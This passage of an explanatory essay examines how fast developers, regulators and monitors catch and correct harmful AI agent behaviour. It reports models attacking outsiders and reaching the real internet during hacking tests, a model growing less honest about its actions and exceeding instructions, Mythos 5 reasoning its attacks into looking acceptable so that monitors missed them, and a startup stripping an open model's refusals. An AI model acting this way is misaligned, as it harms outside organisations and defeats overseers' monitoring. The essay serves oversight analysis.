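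Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 also attacked often in this replay despite their low attack rates in the 100 challenges, probably in part because the replay started with an attack already under way. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's own simulations, compared with roughly 80% for the older Mythos 5.

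These results complicate before-and-after tests, which work poorly if the newer model is better at recognizing the test. Asking the model what it would do is no substitute, since Mythos 5's answers did not match its actions.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

AISI's announcement followed a similar one from OpenAI. According to Paubox, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated research environment and had deliberately reduced some safeguards. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, found a way onto the internet. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a likely source of information about the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models were responsible for the resulting security incident.

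iTnews dates OpenAI's disclosure to July 21, 2026, and Paubox dates its statement to July 27. OpenAI may have made more than one. Neither date shows how long the models were active or how soon somebody stopped them, so they can't be used to calculate a response delay. They do show when an ordinary person could first have objected to OpenAI's role, which was after the event.

The dates of Anthropic's incidents are better documented, and the incidents show how long such harm can go unnoticed. On July 30 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside organizations' systems during hacking tests. The earliest was in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Two of the organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

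In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) made the case public on September 9, more than seven months after it happened. In all four cases the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records before the July announcement but missed the January case because it overlooked a set of records from tests with internet access. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents would have made little difference, since they generally run from when the company learns of an incident. The public could not have objected either, because neither the victims nor Anthropic knew about the case.

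### A cancelled model and a ban from the freeways

Developers and regulators can sometimes act faster than this. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after its own tests. Pearl (2026) summarized The Wall Street Journal's account on September 28 in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model had become less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

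The delay, measured from the first public objection, was negative because the public never received the model. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise, made after the 2025 flattery problem, that behavior problems could block a launch, so it looks like real progress.

But OpenAI alone decides which faults are serious enough. AISI tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI still released it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated, and the model might behave differently with real targets.

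Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up at the first difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A developer that responds to complaints about an agent giving up too early can therefore make it more likely to exceed its instructions, much as correcting a chatbot's flattery can make it too cold.

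Waymo's driverless cars are a different kind of agent, and their mistakes happen in public. California barred them from freeways on November 11, 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

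The authorities had their own officers on the road, so they did not have to wait for a company to disclose anything. They could also stop the dangerous activity without deciding what was wrong with the software. Waymo could switch off freeway driving centrally and keep its city service, which provided more than half a million rides a week.

The ban, which was a restriction rather than a repair, led to Waymo's second nationwide pause of freeway rides in 2026. The first pause had evidently not settled the matter for long. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by November 30 Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

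Waymo's best defense is its overall record. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is a good reason to keep the cars on city streets but a weaker argument against the freeway ban, because cars with an excellent average record can still have a specific fault in a rare situation, such as a closed road.

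### How long people take to review a flag

Inside AI companies, monitoring programs do the work that the highway patrol did in California. These programs, usually AI models themselves, read what agents do and flag anything suspicious. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose measuring how long a company then takes to deal with a correct flag. The authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misbehavior. Their measure adds three delays:

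time to review and patch = action to flag + flag to review + review to remedy

They illustrate it with an incident OpenAI disclosed, without identifying it as the Hugging Face incident. A monitor flagged the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run 2.5 hours after that. Nearly 90% of the roughly 2 hours and 48 minutes passed after the review began. Faster monitoring would have saved at most 15 minutes, while authority to pause an agent before investigating could have saved much more.

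Correcting a chatbot within two and a half hours would be extremely fast. In one recent experiment, a coding agent took about ten seconds to complete a short task, and at that speed it could finish around 900 in the same period. A response has to arrive before the next consequential change, which an agent may make in its next step.

Delays grow when many flags arrive together. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week:

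5,000 flags ÷ 50 reviews per week = 100 weeks

Clearing the backlog would take almost two years, and some of the agents might still be running during that time. The paper suggests that governments treat a rising review time as a warning, since it could mean that a company's staff are no longer keeping up.

The example is useful but probably exaggerates the backlog. The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic, where monitors already flag about 100,000 records a week and software narrows these down before people see any. Another 5,000 flags would add only 5%. Reviewing them would take 100 weeks only if the software passed every one to a person and the company neither assigned more reviewers nor paused the agents. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

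The software may pick the wrong 50, which is more worrying. By their estimate, people at Anthropic see no more than about one in a million of the records on its most-used internal platform. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of how reliably human reviewers at AI companies catch what the monitors miss. They propose planting known faults among the agents' work and counting how many go undetected, as American airport security does when it adds pictures of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images.

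A fast review also doesn't help if nothing gets flagged. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers often keep such files. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the model's behavior in a separate incident because its reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

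### Responding at the agent's own speed

People can't review every step of an agent's work, so some researchers want the response to be automatic as well. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a system that works inside the agent's own cycle of planning and acting:

1. A developer writes rules in ordinary language. Each one names a tool, describes an incident and lists what to do about it. One rule covers copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and check for others.
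2. After each step, the agent checks the rules for the tool it has just used.
3. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and ends the task.
4. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future, before any action takes place.

They tested AIR on agents that wrote code, operated a simulated household robot or used a web browser. It detected over 90% of incidents.

| Average time in seconds | Coding | Household robot | Web browser |
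|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the task | 10 | 21 | 74 |
| Checking for an incident | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Containing and repairing it | 11 | 22 | 26 |
| Writing a rule against a repeat | 49 | 94 | 36 |

An incident that AIR detects is over within about 40 seconds, while human reviewers take hours. The comparison is unfairly favorable to AIR, because its incidents were known dangers in standard tests, while the OpenAI staff had to understand something unexpected.

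A fast response also can't undo every incident. Of the 25 kinds of coding incident, 18 could not be repaired. AIR detected all 25 cases in which an agent posted sensitive files online, but by then the files were public. AIR checks a step only after the agent has completed it, so the new rule can only prevent later incidents.

Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers they were about to test. Developers can't do this for dangers nobody has thought of. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection for coding agents fell to about 85%, and some of its remedies, such as restoring a deleted file, were impossible.

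AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.5%, which would be a nuisance in a company running thousands of agents. Its checks also made harmless tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

The most serious limit is that the agent judges its own conduct. That may be enough to catch an honest mistake, such as leaving a file in the wrong folder, but it would be a poor safeguard against an agent like Mythos 5, which kept finding reasons why its attack was allowed. Xiao, Sun and Chen suggest running a small separate model alongside the agent and sending doubtful cases to a person. A separate judge seems essential for any agent that could do serious harm.

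### The case that hosted agents are easier to control

If agents run on the developer's own computers, they are arguably easier to correct than this suggests, because the developer can record every action and stop every copy at once. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour, faster than any chatbot company has corrected a fault in tone.

A company can also use records to look for harm that nobody reported. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Few institutions could examine their own past conduct so thoroughly, but relying on Claude to review its own behavior is an obvious weakness.

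A central operator can also add a safeguard that acts before harm occurs. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes a new Anthropic classifier that checks whether an agent is trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier can block an action before the agent carries it out, end the task and alert a person. It avoids two of AIR's weaknesses because it is separate from the agent and doesn't have to wait for the step to finish.

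The argument is right about what a developer can do but less convincing about what developers will do, because the January records existed for months before anyone looked at them properly. Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it has already sent out. In AISI's test, one agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove them.

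Outsiders also can't insist on seeing the records. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that even AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests after the summer's incidents. If central control is the main safeguard, the public must either trust the company that holds it or give someone else the right to check on that company.

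### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or switch off other people's copies. It can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one, and those who want to misuse the model have the strongest reason to do so.

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model with public weights that can work as an agent. On August 31 Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a version from which it had removed much of the model's tendency to refuse requests. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reported on the launch on September 2. Abliteration advertises that its AI "doesn't say no" and that the new version will do offensive hacking work that other models decline. The company still blocks text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

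Z.ai's safeguards lasted less than a month. Abliteration says its method leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. If the public objected to the new version, Abliteration could stop selling it, but Z.ai could not take back the weights, and someone else could make the same change.

The product also addresses a complaint many customers made after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, that the model refused harmless questions about biology and computer security. A company that hosts its own model has to weigh such complaints against the risk of misuse. When the weights are public, anyone who dislikes the balance can change it without asking, and the people who might be harmed have no say.

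No one can correct an open-source model after release, so the developer's main chance to act is before then. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for published biological models, but that further training by someone else might undo it. Governments can also check models before release, but Wright notes that the US government's voluntary safety checks for new models, introduced in August, exempt all open-source ones.
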